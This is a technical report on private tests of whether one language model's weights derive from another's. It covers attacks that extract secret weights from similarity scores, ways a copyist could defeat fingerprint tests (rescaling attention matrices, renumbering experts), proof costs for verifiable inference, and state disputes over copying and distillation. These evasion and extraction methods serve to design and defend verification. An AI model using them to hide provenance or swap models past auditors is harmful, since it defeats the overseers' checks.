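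The attacker also needs to start from a model that the test reports as a match. A face recognition system accepts one stranger in a hundred, but a lineage test should almost never match an unrelated model. An attacker who knows the respondent's base model can start there and only has to find how the respondent's model differs from it. For a small LoRA fine-tune of a model like Llama-2-7B, about four million numbers might specify these changes. Even an attacker who could take full advantage of this structure would need about 80 million comparisons, which would take roughly 50 years.

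Testing a guess is much easier. A company that suspects a rival of building on a certain open-weight model can submit that model as its own and get the answer from one comparison. The rival may have used the model legally but have business reasons to keep this secret.

If the protocol accepts any list of numbers, a company can test several guesses at once. The sum of three unrelated vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each one. If the rival's model scores 0.99 against one of the three, it scores about 0.57 against the sum, which is above a threshold of 0.5. With 30 candidates, the company could find the group of three that contains the ancestor in ten comparisons, then identify the ancestor in at most two more.

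### Defences

The program can compare the score with the threshold and release only the verdict, which hides the amount of further training and makes reconstruction much harder. In the face recognition experiments, attackers who saw only a yes or no needed at least twenty times as many attempts as those who saw the score.

Rounding the score is a weaker defence. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey of attacks on biometric systems, describes hill-climbing attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly makes small changes to a fake image and keeps those that raise the score. One version adjusted each quarter of a face image separately and worked even though the system released only rounded scores. *Security in biometric systems* (2020) suggests returning made-up scores that leave the decision unchanged, but in a lineage test, releasing no score is simpler.

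The parties should also fix the threshold permanently. If the claimant could repeat the comparison with thresholds of its choice, it could halve the range of possible scores each time. Seven answers would locate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.

Making the attacker commit to its inputs before the first comparison stops the yes-or-no attack, which depends on choosing each input based on the previous answer. It doesn't stop an attacker who sees exact scores, because that attacker can prepare all its inputs in advance, as in the toy example. Commitments are also so easy to make that a company could make thousands of them, including one for every open-weight model. The rules should therefore state which commitment represents which of the company's own models, and allow only those commitments into the test.

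Even a generous limit on the number of comparisons rules out reconstructing the secret weights, because ten yes-or-no answers, for example, can convey at most ten bits. The limit should apply to the respondent's model rather than to each claimant, who could otherwise get more answers through subsidiaries or partners. But no workable limit can prevent a party from testing a guess, since that takes only one comparison.

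Rahimi and colleagues also suggest watching for sequences of inputs chosen to find the threshold. In a joint computation, neither party can see the other's inputs, so each can only count the other's. An enclave program could record earlier inputs and refuse a new one that is suspiciously similar to any of them.

The parties could require a performance proof, like that of Liang and colleagues, to show that each input is a working language model. This would exclude an input with one non-zero weight or the sum of three unrelated models, since neither is usable as a language model.

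This defence isn't enough if the protocol releases exact scores. Suppose the attacker submits a working model, (0, 2, 1, 3), whose dot product with the secret (3, −1, 2, 0) is 0. The attacker then raises the model's first weight from 0 to 0.1 and resubmits it. The dot product rises to 0.3, so the first secret weight is 0.3/0.1 = 3. Changing a single weight in a real model would hardly affect its performance, so the altered model would still pass the proof. An unmodified open-weight model would pass too, so the defence also doesn't stop a party from testing guesses about ancestry.

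**Added noise.** The parties can add a random number to the score before they release it or compare it with the threshold. They have to generate the number jointly, because a party that chose it alone could determine the verdict.

The published scores of Zeng and colleagues show what this would do to the error rate. The hardest cases were the descendant BiLLa, at 82.56%, and the two independent OPT models, at 46.29%. With a threshold of 64%:

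| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of missing BiLLa | Chance of wrongly linking the OPT models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 percentage points | 3.2% | 3.8% |

The similarity scores of Alpaca and Chinese-LLaMA differ by 6.4 points. Adding 5 points of noise to a released score would only partly hide this difference. Adding 10 points would hide it fairly well, but would produce a wrong verdict in about one in thirty hard cases. Reporting only whether the score passes the threshold hides the difference completely without adding any errors.

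Repeated comparisons can also average out noise. If the parties draw fresh noise each time, averaging 100 results reduces its standard deviation from 10 points to 1. Noise might slow a threshold search, but limiting the number of comparisons is more reliable and doesn't affect the verdict.

The best combination is therefore a fixed threshold, a one-bit answer, registered commitments and few comparisons. A proof that the input works helps mainly against bundled guesses.

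### The true answer

None of these defences can hide the true answer from whoever is meant to receive it. The parties could have it delivered only to an arbitrator, but the claimant and respondent will both learn it from the verdict.

The parties can choose a question whose answer reveals less. If the claimant built its model on LLaMA-7B, a "yes" to the question "Are these models related?" might reveal only that the respondent used the same base model.

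The parties can avoid this by removing the public ancestor from the comparison. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the two models' scores against the ancestor and *s*_AB their score against each other. The cosine of what remains after each owner subtracts the part that points in the ancestor's direction is:

(*s*_AB − *s*_A *s*_B) / √((1 − *s*_A²)(1 − *s*_B²))

Zeng and colleagues' table has the scores needed to try this. Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, which come from the same project, scored 93.57% and 91.35% against LLaMA-7B and 97.44% against each other, so the formula gives 0.83. For Chinese-LLaMA and Guanaco, which share only LLaMA-7B, it gives 0.01. Among Chinese-LLaMA, Chinese-Alpaca, Guanaco and BiLLa, it gives between about 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair except the first two.

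Each owner can subtract the public part independently, without changing the joint computation. A respondent that never used LLaMA-7B would also score near zero, so a "no" wouldn't reveal whether the respondent had used it. This is a calculation from one published table, and it would need testing on many more models before a court could rely on it. It may be less accurate for light fine-tunes, because little remains after the subtraction. For Alpaca, the remainder is about 3% of the original length.

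The claimant still learns something from either answer to this narrower question: a "yes" means the respondent's model shares training with its own beyond the public ancestor, and a "no" means this respondent probably didn't copy its work. A respondent that must keep either fact secret can protect itself only by refusing the test.

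## Time, memory and bandwidth for the largest models

Nobody appears to have run a private lineage test on a model with a trillion weights, so anyone planning one has to extrapolate from smaller experiments. The cost depends mostly on which of three jobs the test involves:

- **Committing to the weights** means processing every weight once.
- **Proving a fingerprint** means proving a calculation on the weights, such as multiplying the matrices of two blocks.
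- **Proving a full run** means proving everything the model does to every token of a text.

A test based on the invariant terms needs a commitment to the weights and a fingerprint proof, but not a full run of the model. A full run is necessary if the fingerprint is a refusal vector, or if an auditor wants proof that a service uses the committed weights.

The model's design matters too. A dense model, such as Llama-2-7B, uses all its weights for every token. Scaled up to a trillion weights in the same proportions, Llama-2-7B might have 128 blocks, a width of 25,600 and about 68,000 hidden units per block. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion, or 4%, for any one token. With the same share, a trillion-weight model would use about 40 billion.

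Either model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight.

### Committing to a trillion weights

An enclave or a neutral expert only needs to compute an ordinary hash. Hashing 2 TB takes 33 minutes at a cautiously assumed speed of 1 GB per second, and several processor cores can share the work.

Zero-knowledge proofs usually need a special commitment that the prover can use in calculations. Two systems give very different estimates:

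- Liang and colleagues needed 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor from 2020. For a trillion weights, that comes to 124,000 to 142,000 seconds, or 34 to 39 hours. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, so this extrapolates by a factor of 77.
- FlashProve, a newer system, took 2,324 seconds to commit to Llama 4 Maverick on an H100, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. That is 5.8 seconds per billion weights, or 1.6 hours for a trillion. The extrapolation is only by a factor of 2.5.

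The H100 is a faster chip, but the methods also differ. Liang and colleagues' commitment uses elliptic curves, which require slow arithmetic on large numbers, while FlashProve uses hashes and 64-bit arithmetic. Hashes are also better for dated commitments, which may have to stay binding for years. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve version, letting a copyist claim to have committed to different weights.

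FlashProve's commitment supports proofs for up to about 16 million requests. That is more than enough for a dispute, but a busy service that proved every response would have to renew the commitment.

If a company published only an ordinary hash before the dispute began, it would have to prove that the hash and the new commitment cover the same weights in order to use the hash's date. Solberg's prover takes between 1.3 and 2.8 millionths of a second for each step of BLAKE3, a common hash function, and each step covers 64 bytes. A 2 TB file needs about 31 billion steps, so the proof would take 11 to 24 hours. The largest batch timed covered about 17 MB of data, and the prover isn't zero-knowledge yet. An enclave could do the same check in the time it takes to read the file.

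### The falling cost of proving a full run

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-13B on 2,048 tokens. Dividing the time by the number of weights and the number of tokens gives 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which brought this down to 0.56 picoseconds for each weight in use. Solberg's Sable, an independent system, reaches similar speeds on dense models:

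| System | Model | Tokens | Graphics processor | Time | Picoseconds per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 253 s | 0.48 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 0.75 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56, counting only weights in use |

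Better hardware explains part of the improvement. Solberg's processor has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100. Calculating with smaller numbers also helps. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers and Sable uses 31-bit numbers, while zkLLM uses numbers of about 255 bits.

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights, so for now they suit open-weight models. FlashProve's proofs do hide the weights.

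According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve needs one 80 GB H100 GPU, 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of system memory. The weights pass through the GPU in pieces about the size of a layer. Each proof is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. According to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, and produced a 93.6 GB proof.

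#### What a 1,024-token proof would take

At FlashProve's rate of 0.56 picoseconds per weight per token, a dense model with a trillion weights would take 0.56 seconds per token, so a run of 1,024 tokens would take 573 seconds, or nearly ten minutes. Sable's rates give 8 to 13 minutes for the same run, and zkLLM's rate gives 8.6 hours. FlashProve's published results are for a mixture of experts, so its rate may not apply exactly to a dense model.

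Batch size strongly affects the speed of a mixture-of-experts model. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives speeds of 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. At those speeds, one request of 1,024 tokens takes 59 seconds and a batch of 24 takes about 221 seconds. These two timings fit a formula of 52 seconds per batch plus 7 milliseconds per token. The formula predicts 508 seconds for a batch of 64, compared with 531 seconds at the measured speed of 123.31 tokens per second.

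The fixed part probably comes from work on the whole set of weights, since even 1,024 tokens are enough to call on most of the experts. A trillion-weight model with the same share of weights in use is 2.5 times as large in both respects, so both parts should grow 2.5 times:

- One request would take about 147 seconds.
- A batch of 24 would take about 9 minutes, or 23 seconds per request.
- The prover would need about 725 GB of ordinary memory, which large servers have.

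Solberg's results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, are 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds per weight in use. At those rates, each request would take 2.3 to 4.3 minutes.

If a substitute model produces 1% of responses, 299 proofs give a 95% chance of catching it. On one H100, those proofs would take about two hours for the mixture of experts and 48 hours for the dense model, and more processors would reduce the time. Using FlashProve to prove every response a service produces would take 72 to 94 times as much graphics processor time as ordinary inference.

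#### Limits that matter in a dispute

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. If an auditor can check only short requests, a respondent can answer those with a clean model and use the stolen one for long documents. Sable has proved sequences of 16,384 tokens, but attention requires a lot of computation at that length because the model relates every token to all earlier ones. Proving one such sequence took 1.57 times as long as proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens.

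By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Unlike FlashProve, Sable checks random sampling, using a seed fixed in advance.

Both systems have had unusually careful testing but could still contain errors. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in the proof assistant Lean, but according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

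### Number formats

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while services usually run models on rounded decimals (floating-point numbers). The rounding depends on details such as the order in which a chip adds numbers, so the same model can give slightly different results on the same prompt. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving a whole-number version of the model.

That version doesn't behave exactly like the original. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit model had different most likely tokens at 13.7% of positions. Sable's version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, down from 83.2%. For FlashProve, the most likely token differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another.

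These differences could make an honest respondent fail a strict check. Suppose an auditor demands proof of a 500-token reply that the service produced with its ordinary software. At a rate of 6.8%, about 34 of the tokens would differ from the whole-number version's choices. The respondent could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its customers, but that wouldn't help with replies the claimant collected before the dispute.

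In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes to prove the floating-point calculation itself. The provider records values while the model runs, and later proves that randomly chosen steps are each correct to within that step's rounding error. Since each check starts from the recorded inputs, small errors can't build up over many layers.

With this design's default settings, a provider can get up to just under half of the calculation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving time by about 6.6. Song reports complete proofs of this kind only for models with up to 0.6 billion weights, and the proof for the largest took 450 seconds. The proof that this version hides all the provider's secrets is unfinished.

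Number formats matter less for fingerprints, because rounding the weights hardly changes a similarity score. But the prover still has to convert the weights to whole numbers, and a respondent could commit to numbers that didn't come from its model. Sable's conversion program always gives the same result from the same weights, so anyone can check the conversion of an open-weight model by repeating it. For secret weights, the respondent would have to prove that the conversion was done correctly or run it in an enclave.

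### Proving a fingerprint

For the dense model, computing the invariant terms of the last two blocks takes about 54 trillion multiplications, as many as the model performs to process 54 tokens. At FlashProve's rate of 0.56 seconds per token, the proof would take 54 × 0.56 = 30 seconds. It could take less time, because the invariant terms involve only matrix products and no non-linear steps, or more, because the prover also has to connect the calculation to the commitment. Either way, the proof requires much less work than the commitment.

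Using the terms from all 128 blocks would expose any dummy layers that a copier had added. It also multiplies the work by 64, which raises the estimated time to about 32 minutes.

Although a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, this doesn't reduce the work of fingerprinting it. The fingerprint has to include every expert, since a copyist could otherwise hide the copied experts among new ones. If the model had 60 blocks, proving the terms from two of them would take about a minute. A copyist could also renumber the experts. Adding up the matrix products of all the experts in a block would counter this, because the order of a sum doesn't matter, but nobody appears to have tested how well such a sum separates descendants from unrelated models.

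For a refusal vector from 500 prompts of 20 tokens each, the prover has to cover full runs on 10,000 tokens:

- For the dense model, 10,000 × 0.56 = 5,600 seconds, or about 93 minutes.
- For the mixture of experts, 2.5 × (52 + 70) = 305 seconds, or about five minutes.

Both figures assume that someone adapts FlashProve to output a model's internal values instead of its next token.

### Joint computation and bandwidth

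To compare all their weights jointly, the claimant and respondent would first have to exchange shares. At 8 bytes per share, a trillion weights become 8 TB, which takes about 1.8 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second. The three dot products of the cosine test would then take 64 years and use about 18,000 TB of data at Keller's rate of 67 seconds per 100,000 numbers, which includes full protection against cheating. Even if it ran a thousand times faster, the computation would take more than three weeks.

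A sketch avoids nearly all of this. Its 10,000 numbers take up 80 KB whatever the size of the model, and a 10-gigabit connection carries them in less than a tenth of a millisecond. The joint test takes about 20 seconds, the same as for a small model.

Each owner still has to make its sketch, which for the weights themselves takes 10,000 × 1 trillion = 10¹⁶ additions. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion additions per second, a plausible rate for current chips, would finish in 100 seconds. Reading the 2 TB of weights from a disk at 5 GB per second takes longer, about seven minutes. The exact permutation test needs sketches of 100 versions of the claimant's model, which would take nearly three hours at 100 seconds each.

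Sketching the invariant terms is much faster, because the six tables contain about 100 million numbers for any model. The sketch takes about a trillion additions, or one ten-thousandth of the work. Proving that the sketch came from the committed weights would take little longer than the fingerprint proof.

Much research on secure computation for language models addresses the harder problem of running one party's secret prompt through another party's secret model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that secure computation adds significant overhead to running a model, much of it from communication between the parties. A lineage test rarely needs such a joint run, since each owner can run its own model alone. A joint run would be useful mainly if an examiner wanted to keep the test prompts secret from the owners.

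### Memory and matching in an enclave

*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that protected hardware is typically not yet practical for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A lineage test needs less memory because it can load one block at a time, while a service has to keep all its weights loaded to respond to customers quickly. A block of the dense model takes up about 16 GB, so the same block from both models fits on an 80 GB graphics processor. Both files can stay encrypted on disk during the comparison. Sending each file to the enclave takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

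Optimal matching is the bottleneck because the work can grow with the cube of the number of hidden units. At a billion steps per second, matching one block of Llama-2-7B takes at most 22 minutes. Matching 68,000 units takes at most about 320 trillion steps, or 3.7 days at the same speed. Computing the cosines used in the matching would take only a second or two on a graphics processor.

Sampling could shorten the matching. The program would pick 10,000 units at random from each model's block and apply double matching to those. If one model is a renumbered copy of the other, about 1,500 of the units in each sample have their counterpart in the other sample, and the gate and up pairings should agree on nearly all of them. For unrelated models, the pairings would agree on about one unit by chance. Matching the samples takes at most 17 minutes per pairing. Nobody appears to have tried this approach,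 and a heavily altered copy might give a weaker signal.

A mixture of experts makes matching easier, because it divides the hidden units into small groups. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per block, with 768 units each. Matching every expert of one model with every expert of the other takes at most 7.4 trillion steps, less than a hundredth of what matching all 98,304 units at once could take. The program would then also have to pair up the experts, in case a copyist has renumbered them.

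### The routes side by side

The table gives estimated times for a trillion weights. The times for the hash, the joint computation and the matching are for ordinary processors, and the rest are for one graphics processor.

| Route and test | Estimated time | Largest relevant trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hash, for an expert or an enclave | 33 minutes | Routine at this size |
| Commitment for zero-knowledge proofs | 1.6 hours (FlashProve) to 39 hours (zkLLMPoT) | 400.7 billion weights |
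| Proof that links it to an older hash | 11 to 24 hours | 17 MB of data, not zero-knowledge |
| Proof of the invariant terms from two blocks | 30 seconds (dense) or about a minute (experts) | None known |
| Proof of a refusal vector | 93 minutes (dense) or 5 minutes (experts) | None known |
| Proof of one 1,024-token run | 10 minutes (dense) or 2.5 minutes (experts) | 400.7 billion weights (experts) |
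| Joint cosine of all the weights | 64 years | 100,000 numbers |
| Joint cosine of two sketches | 20 seconds, after minutes of preparation | 100,000 numbers |
| Hidden-unit matching for one block in an enclave | Up to 3.7 days, or 17 minutes with samples | 70 billion weights, outside an enclave |

Hashing the weights, sketching them and comparing two sketches are practical with existing software. Commitments and proofs of short runs have worked on models with nearly half a trillion weights, so reaching a trillion is a modest step. Proofs that tolerate floating-point rounding have worked only on small models. Nobody appears to have built a fingerprint proof for a language model of any size, or connected one to a joint computation.

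Computing time would add little to the cost of a lawsuit. At the $2.50 per hour that Solberg quotes for renting a graphics processor, even the 39-hour commitment would cost about $100, and the 299 inference proofs for a dense model about $120. Engineers' time would cost far more, because someone has to write and check the fingerprint proof, and each new model design can require changes. For example, to extend support from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Solberg had to add components for Qwen3's attention and experts.

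## Disputes between rival states

A company that suspects theft can ask a court to order a test. When the suspect works under the protection of a rival state, no court has power over both sides, and a test of secret weights can happen only if that state agrees. A state might ask for a test because it believes somebody stole a model's weights, or because both states have signed an agreement barring building on a listed model.

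### Pangu and Qwen

The best-documented dispute over weights concerns two Chinese companies. As Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* recounts, Huawei released the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model on June 30, 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, uses a very simple test:

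1. In every layer, calculate the standard deviation of the entries of each of the four attention matrices. This gives four curves, with one point per layer.
2. Shift and scale each curve so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Correlate each curve with the same curve of the other model.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

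That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Correlations between different Qwen models reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared training methods. If similar methods can produce 0.9 without descent, 0.927 isn't far outside the normal range. A copyist could also defeat the test in minutes by multiplying a layer's query matrix by some factor and dividing its key matrix by the same factor. This would change the curves but not the model's outputs, because the test's second step removes only a factor common to all layers.

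Huawei's laboratory denied the accusation, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers had also found a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code. The notice is evidence about the code, but developers can reuse code without reusing weights.

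*modelDNA* describes a dispute in which no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers, even though anyone could download both models. People argued for days about a score of 0.927 with nothing to compare it to, until somebody showed it next to the scores of unrelated models. Open weights didn't make up for the lack of an agreed test, threshold or examiner.

A later test leaves less room for argument. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare models with different vocabularies and recognise mixture-of-experts models that someone built from a smaller dense one, which is what HonestAGI alleged. In outline:

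1. Take the embeddings of the tokens that both models share.
2. Calculate the rotation that best turns one model's coordinates into the other's.
3. Find the renumbering of coordinates that agrees best with this rotation. Call the agreement *c*. It equals the model's width *n* for a perfect match.
4. Bound the p-value by *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2). The factor *n*! allows for having picked the best of *n*! renumberings.

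For a model of width 896, the bound on the p-value falls below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 102. Zhang and Goldstein took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has this width, replaced its vocabulary, set the new embeddings to zero and trained the model further. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, too low to be evidence of descent. After 12 billion, it was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. Training had aligned the new embeddings with the old coordinate system because the inherited layers still used it.

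On a public benchmark, every p-value threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gave the same correct verdicts, so rival states would have little reason to argue over the threshold. However, the bound on the p-value assumes that the rotation between independent models is completely random, and the method can miss some combinations of changes made to hide descent. It also can't determine which of two related models came first. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

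### Why weight tests can't settle distillation disputes

The main accusations between the United States and China in 2026 concern training on another model's outputs. In February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

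The US government took up the complaint. A White House memo in April alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" by China to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

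The replies mostly dispute that distillation is wrong or that anyone has shown evidence of it. China's Commerce Ministry called the September claims groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique, and it threatened countermeasures if the US acted on the claims. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, write that the agencies provided no evidence and cite the ministry's July statement that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

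US officials alleged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew on Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public only two weeks before K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic conclusion that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. The timing is a good argument against the idea that K3 depended on Fable 5 from the start, but it doesn't rule out a short final stage of training on Fable 5's outputs or the use of earlier Claude models.

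Comparing weights could settle only some of these disputes:

| Dispute | Allegation | Could a weight comparison settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 (2024) | Copying of a released model | Yes |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B (2025) | Further training of Alibaba's weights | Yes, with an agreed test |
| US laboratories and agencies against Chinese companies (2026) | Training on outputs | No |
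| China's Commerce Ministry against US companies (2026) | Training on outputs | No |

Weight tests treat a student model trained from its own random starting weights as unrelated to its teacher, even if the two share training data. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models with the same starting weights matched clearly despite their different data. When models shared only the data, they developed somewhat similar attention patterns, but their p-values weren't significant.

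A weight test would clear a company accused of distillation whether or not the accusation was true. The company could ask for such a test and publish the result as proof of its innocence. Account records, payment data and tests of behaviour are more relevant evidence. A proof of training could also help if it let an examiner search the committed training data for outputs the accuser had saved, though the company could have reworded them.

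### An accusation of stolen weights

If an American laboratory believes a laboratory in a rival state is running a copy of its model, the US government can request a test and back the request with sanctions or trade restrictions. The rival government could also insist on a test to refute a damaging rumour.

If the suspected model is open-weight, the claimant can download it and compare it with its own model without anyone's permission. It can then publish a zero-knowledge proof of the similarity score, tied to a commitment made before the suspected model came out. This would answer the complaint that an accuser has shown no evidence, but someone would first have to build a working fingerprint proof.

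If both models are secret, the accused may refuse a test for reasons unrelated to guilt. Taking part would confirm that its model exists, a bad protocol could reveal the model's ancestry, and agreeing once would make it harder to refuse the next demand. The claimant also takes a risk, because it must submit its most valuable model to a procedure that its rival helped design. An innocent laboratory may still agree if a negative result would lift sanctions or reassure foreign customers.

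The result would establish less than either government might say in public:

- **Positive.** The two models share training. Dated commitments can show which came first, but not who took the file or whether a government ordered it. The respondent may have bought the weights from a thief or downloaded them after a leak.
- **Negative.** The submitted model doesn't descend from the claimant's, as far as the test can detect. The respondent could hold the stolen weights and have submitted something else.
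- **Refused.** This depends on how often innocent parties refuse.

A refusal to be tested is weaker evidence of guilt when innocent states often refuse too. Suppose the accused state is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 95% of guilty states refuse. If 60% of innocent states also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. If only 5% of innocent states refuse, it rises to 95%. These percentages are invented, but they show why states should agree on a procedure before one accuses another, because a state that has tried the procedure and found it safe has fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

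The wording of a verdict also matters when a false accusation could lead to sanctions. *modelDNA* describes weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation from" another model, and it treats probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 as inconclusive. States could adopt a similar inconclusive verdict, though a third possible result would reveal slightly more than the one bit that a yes-or-no verdict reveals.

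### An agreement that bars building on a listed model

Two states might agree that nobody may build on a certain model, for example because it is unusually good at designing weapons. Inspectors could then demand tests on a schedule, without accusing anyone:

1. The states register a commitment to the listed model.
2. Each state commits to all its own models above an agreed size.
3. The inspectors draw some of these commitments at random.
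4. The parties run the agreed test on them and release only the verdicts.

The procedure is simplest if the listed model is public or both states already have a copy. Each state can then compare its own models with the listed one and prove the results without exposing its weights to a rival's machine. If the listed model is secret, its owner has to take part in every test. The owner's rivals couldn't build on the model without stealing it, so the agreement would mainly guard against theft and leaks.

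States have better reasons to consent here because each gets the same rights over the other, random selection does not suggest guilt, and refusing would itself break the agreement.

With regular inspections, false positives add up. Ritch detected 98.8% of documented parent-child pairs at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of pairs from different laboratories. If inspectors used that threshold on 100 unrelated models and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they instead used a test that gives exact p-values, with a threshold of one in a billion, the chance would be about one in ten million.

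The agreement must also define how much reuse counts as building on the listed model, because a developer could merge a small share of it into another model. *modelDNA* describes a way to measure such shares when the other ingredients are known. Suppose the base is the toy model (3, −1, 2, 0), and two fine-tuned versions are (3, −1, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 2, 0). One merge of the two is (3, −0.7, 1.3, 0). Subtracting the base leaves (0, 0.3, −0.7, 0), which is 70% of the first version's change plus 30% of the second's. With real models, the same subtraction followed by a least-squares fit recovered one merge's published proportions to within 0.011. The calculation is mostly dot products, so the parties could adapt it to joint computation.

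A positive result would be strong evidence of a violation, provided that the test corrects for any public ancestor the models share. A negative result applies only to the declared models, and it doesn't rule out distillation, in which a state trains a fresh model on the listed model's answers. The new model could acquire much of the same dangerous ability and still pass every weight test. An agreement meant to stop abilities from spreading would need a separate rule about outputs and separate evidence to enforce it.

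### How inspectors would check a warhead

Nuclear arms control faces a similar problem. Inspectors want to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them see the design. According to Princeton University, inspectors have instead counted delivery systems, such as submarines and missile silos, without verifying that the warheads were dismantled.

One proposed solution compares each object with a template, using an **information barrier**:

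1. The parties choose a reference warhead. The inspector might pick it from a deployed missile, where a fake would be useless to its owner.
2. A detector measures the reference warhead's radiation, and a sealed computer stores the result.
3. The detector measures the object under inspection.
4. The computer compares the two measurements and switches on a green light if they match or a red one if they don't.

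A warhead's owner has to be sure that the computer used as an information barrier doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't pass a fake warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard for either side to trust. An enclave that holds two secret models is also an information barrier and has the same problem.

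In 2014, the three researchers published a test that has no measurements to hide. Their paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaces the sealed computer with detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Glaser and Goldston (2015) present the steps:

1. The owner secretly preloads two arrays of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead lets many neutrons through, the array starts with few bubbles.
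2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under inspection.
3. A source sends neutrons through both.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector in both arrays has the same expected total, so the image is blank.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles and the reference warhead lets 3,000 neutrons register at one position. The owner preloads 2,000 bubbles. If a fake lets 3,500 neutrons register at that position, the total is 5,500. The excess of 500 is far larger than the random variation of about √5,000, or 71.

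The owner could preload one array with the negative of the fake instead. But the inspector has a 50% chance of putting that array behind the real warhead, where it would produce a visible image. After five rounds, a cheating owner has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected. An honest owner reveals nothing, since the inspector sees only blank images.

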